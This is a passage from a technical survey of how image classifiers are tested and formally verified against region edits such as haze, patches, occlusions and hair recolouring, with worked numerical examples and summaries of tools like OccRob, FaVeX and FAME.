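| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

A higher number means the network withstands more. On images 4 and 52, B has the higher norm-ball result, but A withstands more haze. On the other two images, the networks have the same norm-ball result, but their haze levels differ by up to a factor of two. The table doesn't show how often the rankings disagree, because Paterson and colleagues selected these images from 30 and the radii are coarse. Still, these examples show that a norm-ball result can be a poor guide to which network withstands more haze.

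Different whole-image effects can also favour different networks. Paterson and colleagues' most accurate traffic-sign network was right on 98.8 per cent of clear images. It was more accurate than a similar network over most of the haze range, but less accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. The similar network also did better when contrast increased.

Testing and verification agreed on all 30 traffic signs, but testing missed a failure on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The network's label was wrong at a haze level of 0.072, right again at 0.18 and wrong again at 0.365. Testing reported only the failure at 0.365, because it started at 0.5 and repeatedly halved the interval, which finds the lowest failure only if the label stays wrong once it has changed. The network labelled only 49 per cent of clean photographs correctly, so a more accurate one might behave less erratically. Still, the same kind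 of search could miss the lowest intensity at which a new hair colour changes a label.

The haze formula assumes equal fog everywhere, but real fog hides distant things more than near ones. A tester could use separate segmentation masks to give the car ahead one haze level and the buildings behind it a higher one. This would add a parameter for each entity, or none if distance measurements fixed the ratios between the levels.

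### Why the place matters

A patch's effect depends heavily on where it is placed. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made attack patches at many positions on 50,000 photographs. With one 50 by 50 patch, random placement made a standard ResNet-50 fail on 39 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Using a segmentation model to place the patch over the object raised this to 46 per cent. For 84 per cent of the images, at least one position caused a failure.

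The gap between 46 and 84 per cent suggests that the most damaging patch position is often not the object's location in the mask. A tester who checked patches only on the main entity would miss many failures, and one who averaged over random positions would miss even more.

### OccRob: making the position an input

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, verify all positions by adding layers in front of the network, as a colour prefix does. The inputs describe a rectangle, including its top edge a and its height h. For each row i, the layers calculate how far the rectangle covers it:

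rowᵢ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i − (a + h − 1)))

The first inner ReLU measures how far the row lies above the rectangle, and the second measures how far it lies below. The result is 1 for a covered row and 0 for a row at least one pixel away. The same calculation with the left edge and width gives a value for each column. For a rectangle one pixel high, the formula reduces to the tent-shaped weights that VeriS uses for time-warping.

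The next layers combine the row and column and paint the covered pixels in a colour t:

sᵢⱼ = ReLU(rowᵢ + columnⱼ − 1)

xᵢⱼ = x₀ᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼ (t − x₀ᵢⱼ)

The last step is linear in s because the seed image and the colour are constants. Guo and colleagues give an example with a 2 by 2 image whose pixel values are 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A black one-pixel occlusion at the top right changes 0.6 to 0. If it slides down by half a pixel, it covers half of each pixel on the right, and their values become 0.3 and 0.36.

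The formula for s uses a ReLU because Marabou can't multiply the row and column values together. If the one-pixel occlusion sits halfway between pixels in both directions, each row and column value is 0.5, so s is 0 everywhere and the occlusion disappears. Multiplication would have given each of the four pixels a quarter of the black. With larger rectangles, only the corners are affected, but a proof still applies to occlusions with these weakened corners.

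OccRob also has a "multiform" setting, in which each covered pixel can change independently by up to ε. This is the same as adding noise to one entity, except that the region is a rectangle and can be anywhere in the image. The setting needs one extra input for each covered pixel, or three if the image is in colour.

Guo and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, trained on handwritten digits or traffic signs. For a digit network with 600 ReLUs and a 2 by 2 multiform occlusion with ε = 0.05, they proved 28 of 30 images robust and found violations for the other two. With a 5 by 5 occlusion and ε = 0.4, only eight were robust. Proofs took between two and six minutes on average.

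For one-colour occlusions, verification was up to 30 times faster with the added layers than with the problem written directly as logical constraints. Guo and colleagues also divided the occlusion's possible positions into smaller ranges, which made some cases up to 24 times faster to settle.

Testing every image solves the simplest version of this problem without a verifier. A 5 by 5 square of one fixed colour has 576 whole-pixel positions on a digit image, and testing them all takes under a second at 1,000 images a second. OccRob took about two minutes on average with the 600-ReLU network, though it also covers positions between pixels. Its advantage over testing is greater in the multiform setting, where there are far too many images to test.

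Fixing the position makes larger networks easier to handle. *ModelVerification.jl* (2024) evaluated two residual networks on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, each with a 6 by 6 black block at one random position, so the results don't cover other positions.

### Why changing pixels together helps

In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) show how much it matters whether pixels change together. They study networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1, depending on whether their input is negative.

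Suppose a rectangle at a known position has a single colour c. The input to each first-layer neuron is then mc + q, where m and q are constants, so its output can switch at only one colour, −q/m. If the neurons switch only at c = 0.3 and c = 0.5, all colours between those values produce the same first-layer outputs. The later layers receive only those outputs, so the network gives the same answer for all these colours. Testing 0.3, 0.5, one colour below 0.3, one between the two and one above 0.5 therefore determines the network's answer for every colour in the range.

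Goyal and Dutta's procedure uses each switching colour to represent the range above it. This can miss a range when a neuron switches off as the colour gets lighter, because the neuron is still on at the switching colour. Also testing a colour from inside each range fixes this, and the number of tests still grows only in proportion to the number of first-layer neurons and positions.

If each pixel can change independently, the problem becomes NP-complete. The proof treats each pixel as a true-or-false variable that is true when the pixel's value is at least 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. It then builds a network that changes its label only when the pixels satisfy a given logical formula, so finding pixel values that change the label is as hard as solving the formula.

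The fast method also works for recolouring at a known place. With the intensity A and the product u as inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line on a graph of A against u. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of areas between the lines, which is still manageable in theory.

It doesn't extend to networks with ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a varying value instead of +1 or −1, so later layers can add new switching points. Guo and colleagues prove that occlusion checks on ReLU networks are NP-complete even with one colour. An edit with few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee a quick proof for a deep network.

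### Patches as groups of pixels

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, search for the worst place and the worst change in a single calculation. They divide the image into blocks of pixels, called groups, and let an attacker change k of them. A *group-selection vector* G has an entry of 1 for each group that the attacker selects and 0 for the rest. For every group g, the change must satisfy

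dᵍ ≤ ε Gᵍ

where dᵍ is the straight-line (ℓ₂) distance between the group's old and new pixel values. If Gᵍ is 0, the group can't change.

A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels divides into 196 groups of 2 by 2 pixels. A tester could check all 196 choices separately when k = 1, but k = 10 gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ choices, which is too many to check separately.

Nakagawa and colleagues avoid the choice between groups by replacing the attack set with a larger one that contains it. They compare three versions:

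- the *full-group* set lets every group change by up to ε
- the *ℓ₂* set limits the distance across the whole image to kε
- the *group-lasso* set limits the sum of the group distances to kε

In the four-pixel image, suppose pixels 1 and 2 form one group, pixels 3 and 4 form the other, k = 1 and ε = 0.1. The real attack can change one group by up to 0.1 and must leave the other unchanged. Only the full-group set includes changing both groups by 0.1. The ℓ₂ set also includes changing both by 0.06, because the overall distance is about 0.085, but the group-lasso set excludes it because the sum is 0.12. All three sets include changing both by 0.05.

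A proof for any of these sets holds for the real attack, but the group-lasso set adds the fewest images. When k = 1, ignoring the limits on pixel values, it is the smallest convex set that contains the attack, consisting of the permitted images and their weighted averages.

Nakagawa and colleagues tested this approximation on digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, using networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons and an accuracy of only 44 to 53 per cent. The group-lasso version took less than 3 per cent of the time of the exact group selection, for example 0.08 seconds instead of 116 on the largest network. On 50 images and a network with two layers of 10 neurons, it raised the calculated worst-case score by an average of 0.34 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the ℓ₂ set and 93 per cent for the full-group set.

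The comparison method is exact only about which groups change, because it approximates the ReLUs with a *semidefinite relaxation*, which represents products of neuron values as entries in a matrix and drops one of the conditions that tie them together. The 0.34 per cent therefore doesn't measure how far the result is from the network's real worst case.

A second experiment used 100 digits at full size and allowed one group of four pixels to change. An image counted as verified if changing those pixels could not turn its label into one chosen wrong label.

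| Hidden layers | Training | ε | Group-lasso | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 20 neurons | Ordinary | 0.02 | 86% | 80% |
| Two of 20 neurons | On attacked images | 0.10 | 91% | 70% |
| Three of 100 neurons | Ordinary | 0.02 | 69% | 84% |
| Three of 100 neurons | On attacked images | 0.30 | 69% | 4% |

The 91 per cent is the best of four results, but two earlier methods did better on the larger network with ordinary training. The earlier methods were designed for norm balls, in which every pixel can change, so where they did worse, the harder problem may be part of the reason.

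The changes are also faint for a patch. An ε of 0.10 spread evenly over four pixels changes each one by 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps out of 255, whereas a real sticker can turn hundreds of pixels from black to white. A sticker may also straddle several blocks of the fixed grid, which requires a larger k. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge the grid problem and leave larger images and modern network designs to future work. They describe their method as the first verification framework specialised for patches, though OccRob's multiform occlusions are very similar.

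The groups don't have to be squares, so a tester could use a segmentation model to make each entity a group and check whether the label stays the same after a small change to any one of them. With ten entities and k = 1, however, ten separate checks would be simpler. The relaxation would be useful if several entities could change at once.

Another way to deal with patches is to build a system whose robustness is easier to prove. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) does this for classifiers that give an image several labels. It uses the fact that a patch can be in only one place. Suppose a patch at the left edge could make the classifier miss the car and a patch at the right edge could make it miss the dog. Checking each label separately would count both as possible losses, but if no single patch position could remove both labels, the classifier can lose at most one. Such a guarantee applies only to the defended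 system, not to an existing network used without the defence.

### Grading a change by where it falls

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) grades each edit by how likely it is to change the correct label, instead of fixing a set of permitted edits. Its measure, projected displacement (PD), compares the edit with the differences between the seed image and training images from other classes. An edit that takes the seed image halfway towards one of those training images gets a grade of 1. A version called PD-S counts only pixels inside a mask.

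In symbols, let δ be the edit and v the difference between a training image from another class and the seed image. The grade for that training image is

2 (δ · v)/‖v‖²

where δ · v multiplies the two changes at each pixel and adds up the results. Negative grades count as zero, and the final grade is the highest for any training image in the comparison. PD-S leaves pixels outside the mask out of the sum on top.

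Suppose the seed image is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), the mask covers the first two pixels and the only comparison image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4). Then v = (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4) and ‖v‖² = 0.25. Darkening pixel 4 by 0.2 gives a PD grade of 0.64 but a PD-S grade of 0, because pixel 4 is background. Lightening pixel 1 by 0.2 gives 0.48 on both measures. Darkening pixel 1 by 0.2 gives 0 on both, because it moves the image away from the other class.

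For one real photograph, Muthukumar and colleagues report a PD of 1.4 and a PD-S of 0.0 when only the background is edited, and a PD of 0.68 and a PD-S of 1.78 when only the foreground is edited. By the formula, the two foreground grades should be equal if the edit lies entirely inside the mask, as they are in the four-pixel example. The difference suggests that the edit and mask didn't match exactly or that the calculation used a different scale for PD-S.

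An entity-level check changes only the pixels inside the mask, whereas PD-S lets pixels outside the mask change without limit, because they add nothing to the grade. A network that kept its label for every edit with a low PD-S would therefore have to ignore the background completely. Muthukumar and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by also requiring each edit to lie in a norm ball of radius 16/255. They attack the networks but do not verify them, so the reported accuracies are upper limits on robust accuracy.

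PD-S could help to sort counterexamples. If an edit to hair colour changes a network's answer but gets a low grade, the edited photograph has not moved far towards the training images of the other class, so the failure is harder to excuse. However, PD-S also learns the training data's biases. If most of the light-haired people in a gender dataset are women, lightening a man's hair moves his photograph towards theirs and gets a higher grade. PD-S would then treat the edit as one that might reasonably change the label, which is the mistake the hair check is meant to catch.

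### Choosing a model for a particular worry

The norm ball is a natural choice for sensor noise because noise affects each pixel separately, but its radius needs to be chosen carefully. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one brightness step, a 224 by 224 colour photograph will have about nine or ten values off by more than four steps. Even a radius of five steps would exclude roughly one noisy photograph in twelve.

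Fog, low contrast and an out-of-focus lens are best tested with whole-image edits, each controlled by a single level. Comparing the edited images with real photographs taken in bad weather helps, because a proof up to a haze level of 0.3 means little to someone who doesn't know how thick that fog looks.

The right model for a sticker is a patch whose pixels can take any value. If stickers can appear only on a road sign, the tester can use the sign's mask to rule out other positions, which leaves far fewer to check. Existing proofs for faint patches on small images of digits address a much easier problem, so testing a large network with attacks at many positions is more practical.

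A lamp post or a gloved hand that hides part of an object is closer to a one-colour occlusion than to a patch. A first test that takes little compute is to place the occlusion at every position in a few likely colours. A patterned obstruction needs the patch model.

A region edit suits tests that change the colour of a car or a person's hair. It is the only model in the table that visibly changes the whole entity while preserving its position, its texture and the rest of the scene.

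Proving that a network is robust to two changes separately doesn't prove that it is robust to both at once. Suppose a driving network has a margin of 0.5 between the right decision and the wrong one, and that white paint on the lorry ahead and fog each reduce it by up to 0.3. The network passes both checks but could fail when a white lorry appears in fog. At a fixed level, fog adds one affine layer after the recolouring, so a verifier can check every lorry colour at that level. If the fog level also varies, it is multiplied by the colour settings, which makes the bounds looser.

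## What region checks say about which parts of an image a network uses

A proof about a region also helps explain the network's answer. If the label provably stays the same however the hair pixels change within stated limits, the other pixels are enough to determine the label within those limits. Researchers call such a set of pixels a *verified explanation* or *abductive explanation*.

### Fixed pixels and free pixels

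Divide the pixels of the seed image x₀ into a fixed set E and a free set F. E is a verified explanation if every image x that meets two conditions gets the same label as x₀:

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for i in E

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for i in F

*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) lets the free pixels take any value. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) lets them change only within the limit ε, so the explanation depends on the size of ε.

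The set of all pixels is always an explanation, because it leaves nothing free to change, so only smaller sets are informative. An explanation is *minimal* if freeing any one of its pixels would break the guarantee. It is *minimum* if no other explanation has fewer pixels.

A region check that allows noise inside a mask R therefore tests whether the pixels outside R form an explanation. They can form one even if most of them are also unnecessary.

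### Freeing one pixel at a time

The basic algorithm starts with every pixel fixed. It frees one pixel at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the label stays the same for all permitted values of the freed pixels. If the verifier proves this, the pixel stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. If the verifier always reaches an answer, the final set of fixed pixels is minimal, because a pixel that caused a violation would still cause one after the algorithm freed others.

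The earlier image (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7) has two hair pixels followed by two wall pixels. Label A's score is x₃ + x₄ and label B's is 2(x₁ + x₂), so A leads by 0.5. With ε = 0.12, each free hair pixel can reduce the lead by up to 0.24, and each free wall pixel by up to 0.12. The table shows the lowest possible lead after each attempt.

| Attempt | Hair first | Wall first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pixel 1: 0.26, free | Pixel 3: 0.38, free |
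| 2 | Pixel 2: 0.02, free | Pixel 4: 0.26, free |
| 3 | Pixel 3: −0.10, fixed | Pixel 1: 0.02, free |
| 4 | Pixel 4: −0.10, fixed | Pixel 2: −0.22, fixed |
| Explanation | Both wall pixels | One hair pixel |

Both explanations are minimal, yet they have no pixel in common. A pixel's presence in one minimal explanation therefore doesn't show that the pixel is necessary. The order also affects the size of the explanation. For the same images on a small traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 737 pixels with one ordering rule and 352 with another.

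Finding the minimum explanation is much harder. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, explain that it can take exponentially many verifier calls for general networks. The four-pixel network is an easy exception because each pixel affects the lead separately, so a tester can free the pixels in order of how much each can reduce the lead, starting with the smallest reduction. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even when pixels interact only in small groups.

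Bassan and Katz show that if changing a set of pixels can flip the label, every explanation must contain at least one pixel from that set. A pixel that can flip the label on its own therefore belongs to every explanation. Likewise, when a region check finds a counterexample, every explanation must include at least one pixel from the region, provided the explanations are defined under limits that permit that counterexample.

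### Segments as features

The algorithm makes one verifier call per pixel, so a 28 by 28 digit takes 784 calls and a 224 by 224 photograph takes 50,176. At a minute per call, the photograph would take about 35 days. If a segmentation model divides the photograph into ten segments and the algorithm frees a whole segment at a time, it needs only ten calls, but each may take longer because it frees thousands of pixels at once.

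If an image has very few segments, a tester can find the minimum explanation by trying every combination. A headshot divided into hair, face, clothes and background has only 16 combinations.

Segment-level explanations are less detailed than pixel-level ones. In the four-pixel example, treating the hair and the wall as two segments and freeing the wall first leaves both hair pixels fixed, although fixing one would have been enough. A segment-level explanation also can't show whether the network depends on the hairline or the ends of the hair.

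Bassan and Katz tested segments, which they call *bundles*, on small networks that classify digits and clothing. They used the 100 images in each dataset on which the network was least confident. Every search finished within the one-hour limit, whereas many pixel-level searches had timed out. But the explanations covered more pixels, and the guaranteed ratio of an explanation's size to the smallest possible number of pixels worsened by 352 per cent for digits and 39 per cent for clothing.

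In those experiments, the pixels in a free segment vary independently. Bassan and Katz mention a version in which the pixels change together, but leave it for future work. Entity recolouring would fit that version well. With one intensity input and three colour inputs per entity, ten entities need 40 inputs. The permitted intensities must include zero, so that freeing another entity only adds images to the set. Otherwise, an entity that failed earlier might pass later, and the result might not be minimal.

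The 2023 study found hair violations in 502 photographs. Under this definition, any explanation for one of those photographs that uses the same segments and colour limits must include the hair.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) also uses segments, because explanations made of single pixels can be very fragmented. It keeps segments in which enough pixels have high importance scores, and looks for the strictest threshold at which the network gives the same label from those segments alone. It uses statistical calibration instead of a verifier, so it doesn't prove that the label stays the same under every permitted change to the other segments.

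### FaVeX: separating "needed" from "unknown"

A verifier with a time limit often returns "unknown" for a pixel. The usual algorithm then holds that pixel at its original value, which keeps the guarantee valid but can make an unnecessary pixel look important.

FaVeX, a tool by De Palma and colleagues, sorts pixels into three groups. *Invariants* are pixels that the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the label, *counterfactuals* are pixels for which it found that the label changes, and *unknowns* are pixels it couldn't decide. FaVeX leaves the unknowns free to vary in later verifier calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

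The paper illustrates this with a nine-input medical classifier. The verifier proves that inputs 1 to 5 can vary, finds a counterexample for input 6 and runs out of time on input 7. The usual algorithm then fixes input 7, frees input 8 and runs out of time again on input 9. Its explanation consists of inputs 6, 7 and 9, though it has a counterexample only for input 6. FaVeX instead leaves input 7 free and finds counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9.

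Even a counterfactual may not be needed. The usual run had proved that input 8 could vary together with inputs 1 to 5, so FaVeX's counterexample for input 8 must depend on input 7 varying as well. The example also does not meet the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove any further input free.

FaVeX saves time by first trying to free large batches of pixels. It halves any batch that fails, and switches to one pixel at a time after the first failure on a single pixel. It also reuses the verifier's earlier case splits. When searching for a counterexample, it starts from the most damaging image found in the previous call and varies only the newly freed pixel. On a digit network with two layers of 50 neurons, the batches and the narrower counterexample search reduced the average time from 243 seconds to 48, and the explanation's size stayed at 83 pixels.

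The largest network in the experiments has seven layers and about 230,000 ReLUs, and its developers trained it to be easier to verify. On three images of digits, the usual method fixed an average of 452 of the 784 pixels after four hours per image and found no counterexamples. It included all of these pixels in the explanation because the verifier's results were inconclusive. FaVeX's new definition gave 457 pixels in 74 minutes, made up of 207 counterfactuals, which are supported by counterexamples, and 249 unknowns.

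### FAME: freeing pixels in batches

A network's answer can hold when either of two sets of pixels varies alone but change when both vary together. In the four-pixel example, A still leads by at least 0.02 if only the hair varies and by at least 0.26 if only the wall does, but the lead can fall to −0.22 if both vary. A tester therefore can't conclude from separate proofs for the hair and the wall that the network's answer depends on neither.

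Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, address this by adding up the pixels' possible effects before freeing them. For each rival label i, bound propagation gives an upper limit bᵢ on its lead over the current label when no pixel changes, and an upper limit cᵢⱼ on how much pixel j can add. The method can free a whole set of pixels S if

bᵢ + (sum of cᵢⱼ over j in S) ≤ 0 for every rival i

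For the four-pixel image, b is −0.5. Freeing both wall pixels and one hair pixel gives −0.5 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.24 = −0.02, which is still negative, so all three can be freed in one calculation. Also freeing the last pixel would give 0.22, which is positive.

When every pixel can vary, the limits calculated for a deep network are too loose to free many pixels. FAME therefore calculates limits for images in which at most m pixels vary. It tries different values of m, frees the largest batch of pixels it can, and repeats. It then tests the remaining pixels one at a time. A final run of VeriX+, an earlier tool that uses the exact verifier Marabou, can make the explanation minimal.

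On a small convolutional digit network with ε = 0.05, FAME's explanations averaged 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for VeriX+. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s (333 pixels compared with 313), although the paper claims consistent gains in size and speed.

The results below give an idea of current sizes and times. They don't rank the tools, because the limits and networks differ.

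| Tool and network | Images | ε | Pixels fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaVeX, two layers of 50 neurons | Digits | 0.2 | 83 of 784 | 48 s |
| FaVeX, seven-layer convolutional | Digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 min |
| FaVeX, seven-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 min |
| FAME, small convolutional | Digits | 0.05 | 122 of 784 | 5.6 s |
| FAME, small residual network | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 min |

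The size of an explanation can depend strongly on the tool. On the residual network, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476. The network and the limit on pixel changes were the same, so hundreds of pixels had seemed necessary only because the bounds were loose. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which is puzzling because the last stage can only free more. The averages of 476 and 241 may cover different sets of images.

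### Named concepts

A segment shows where something is, but a network may also respond to the scene as a whole. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use named concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as the features. They match a classifier's internal representation of an image to that of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way, and use CLIP to find a direction for each concept. They erase a concept by removing its direction from the representation. A set of concepts is an explanation if the label stays the same when all the other concepts are erased.

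For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was enough, which suggests that the surroundings contributed to the label. One common explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Such odd results may reveal a spurious association, but Canizales and colleagues note that some networks' explanations could also be less plausible than others' because the classifier and CLIP are poorly matched.

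The method works on networks as large as VGG19, partly because it checks each set of concepts with only one run of the classifier's last layers. This shortcut assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. The representation left after erasing concepts also may not correspond to any possible photograph, so the result is not a proof about edited images.

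### What a proof of invariance leaves open

A network may still use the hair in an image even if a check proves that recolouring the hair cannot change the label. The earlier network with the score x₂ − x₁ − 0.05 depends only on the two pixels in the region, yet it passes the recolouring check on the image (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). If those pixels can instead vary independently by 0.08, the label can change.

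A gender classifier could pass a hair-colour check and still rely heavily on hair length or on whether the person has hair. Testing this requires an edit that reshapes or removes the hair.

A label can also stay the same while its lead almost disappears. In the earlier example, lightening both hair pixels by 0.12 cuts A's lead from 0.5 to 0.02, but the check still passes. Reporting the lowest lead that the verifier can guarantee would show this drop.

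Finally, each proof covers only one photograph. A classifier may not need the hair when the jaw and beard are clear but depend on it when the face is in shadow. Proofs for many photographs can show how often the network doesn't need the hair's exact colour, as long as the tester counts unknown results separately.

### What a violation leaves open

A violation shows that the network is sensitive to a particular edit, which may never occur in ordinary photographs. Suppose a classifier's score depends on the hair's brightness h as follows:

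s = 0.3 − 5 ReLU(h − 0.9)

The label changes when s falls below zero, at h = 0.96. If natural hair in the photographs is never brighter than 0.85, hair brightness has no effect on the classifier in ordinary use. A check that allows h up to 1 would still report a violation.

Restricting the edit to natural hair colours removes this problem. A violation within that range shows that a realistic change of hair colour can change the label for that photograph, which is a fault in a gender classifier. But a falsifier searches for the most damaging colour, so the violation doesn't show how often colour makes a difference. To estimate that, a tester can recolour each person's hair with colours sampled from other photographs and count how many labels change.
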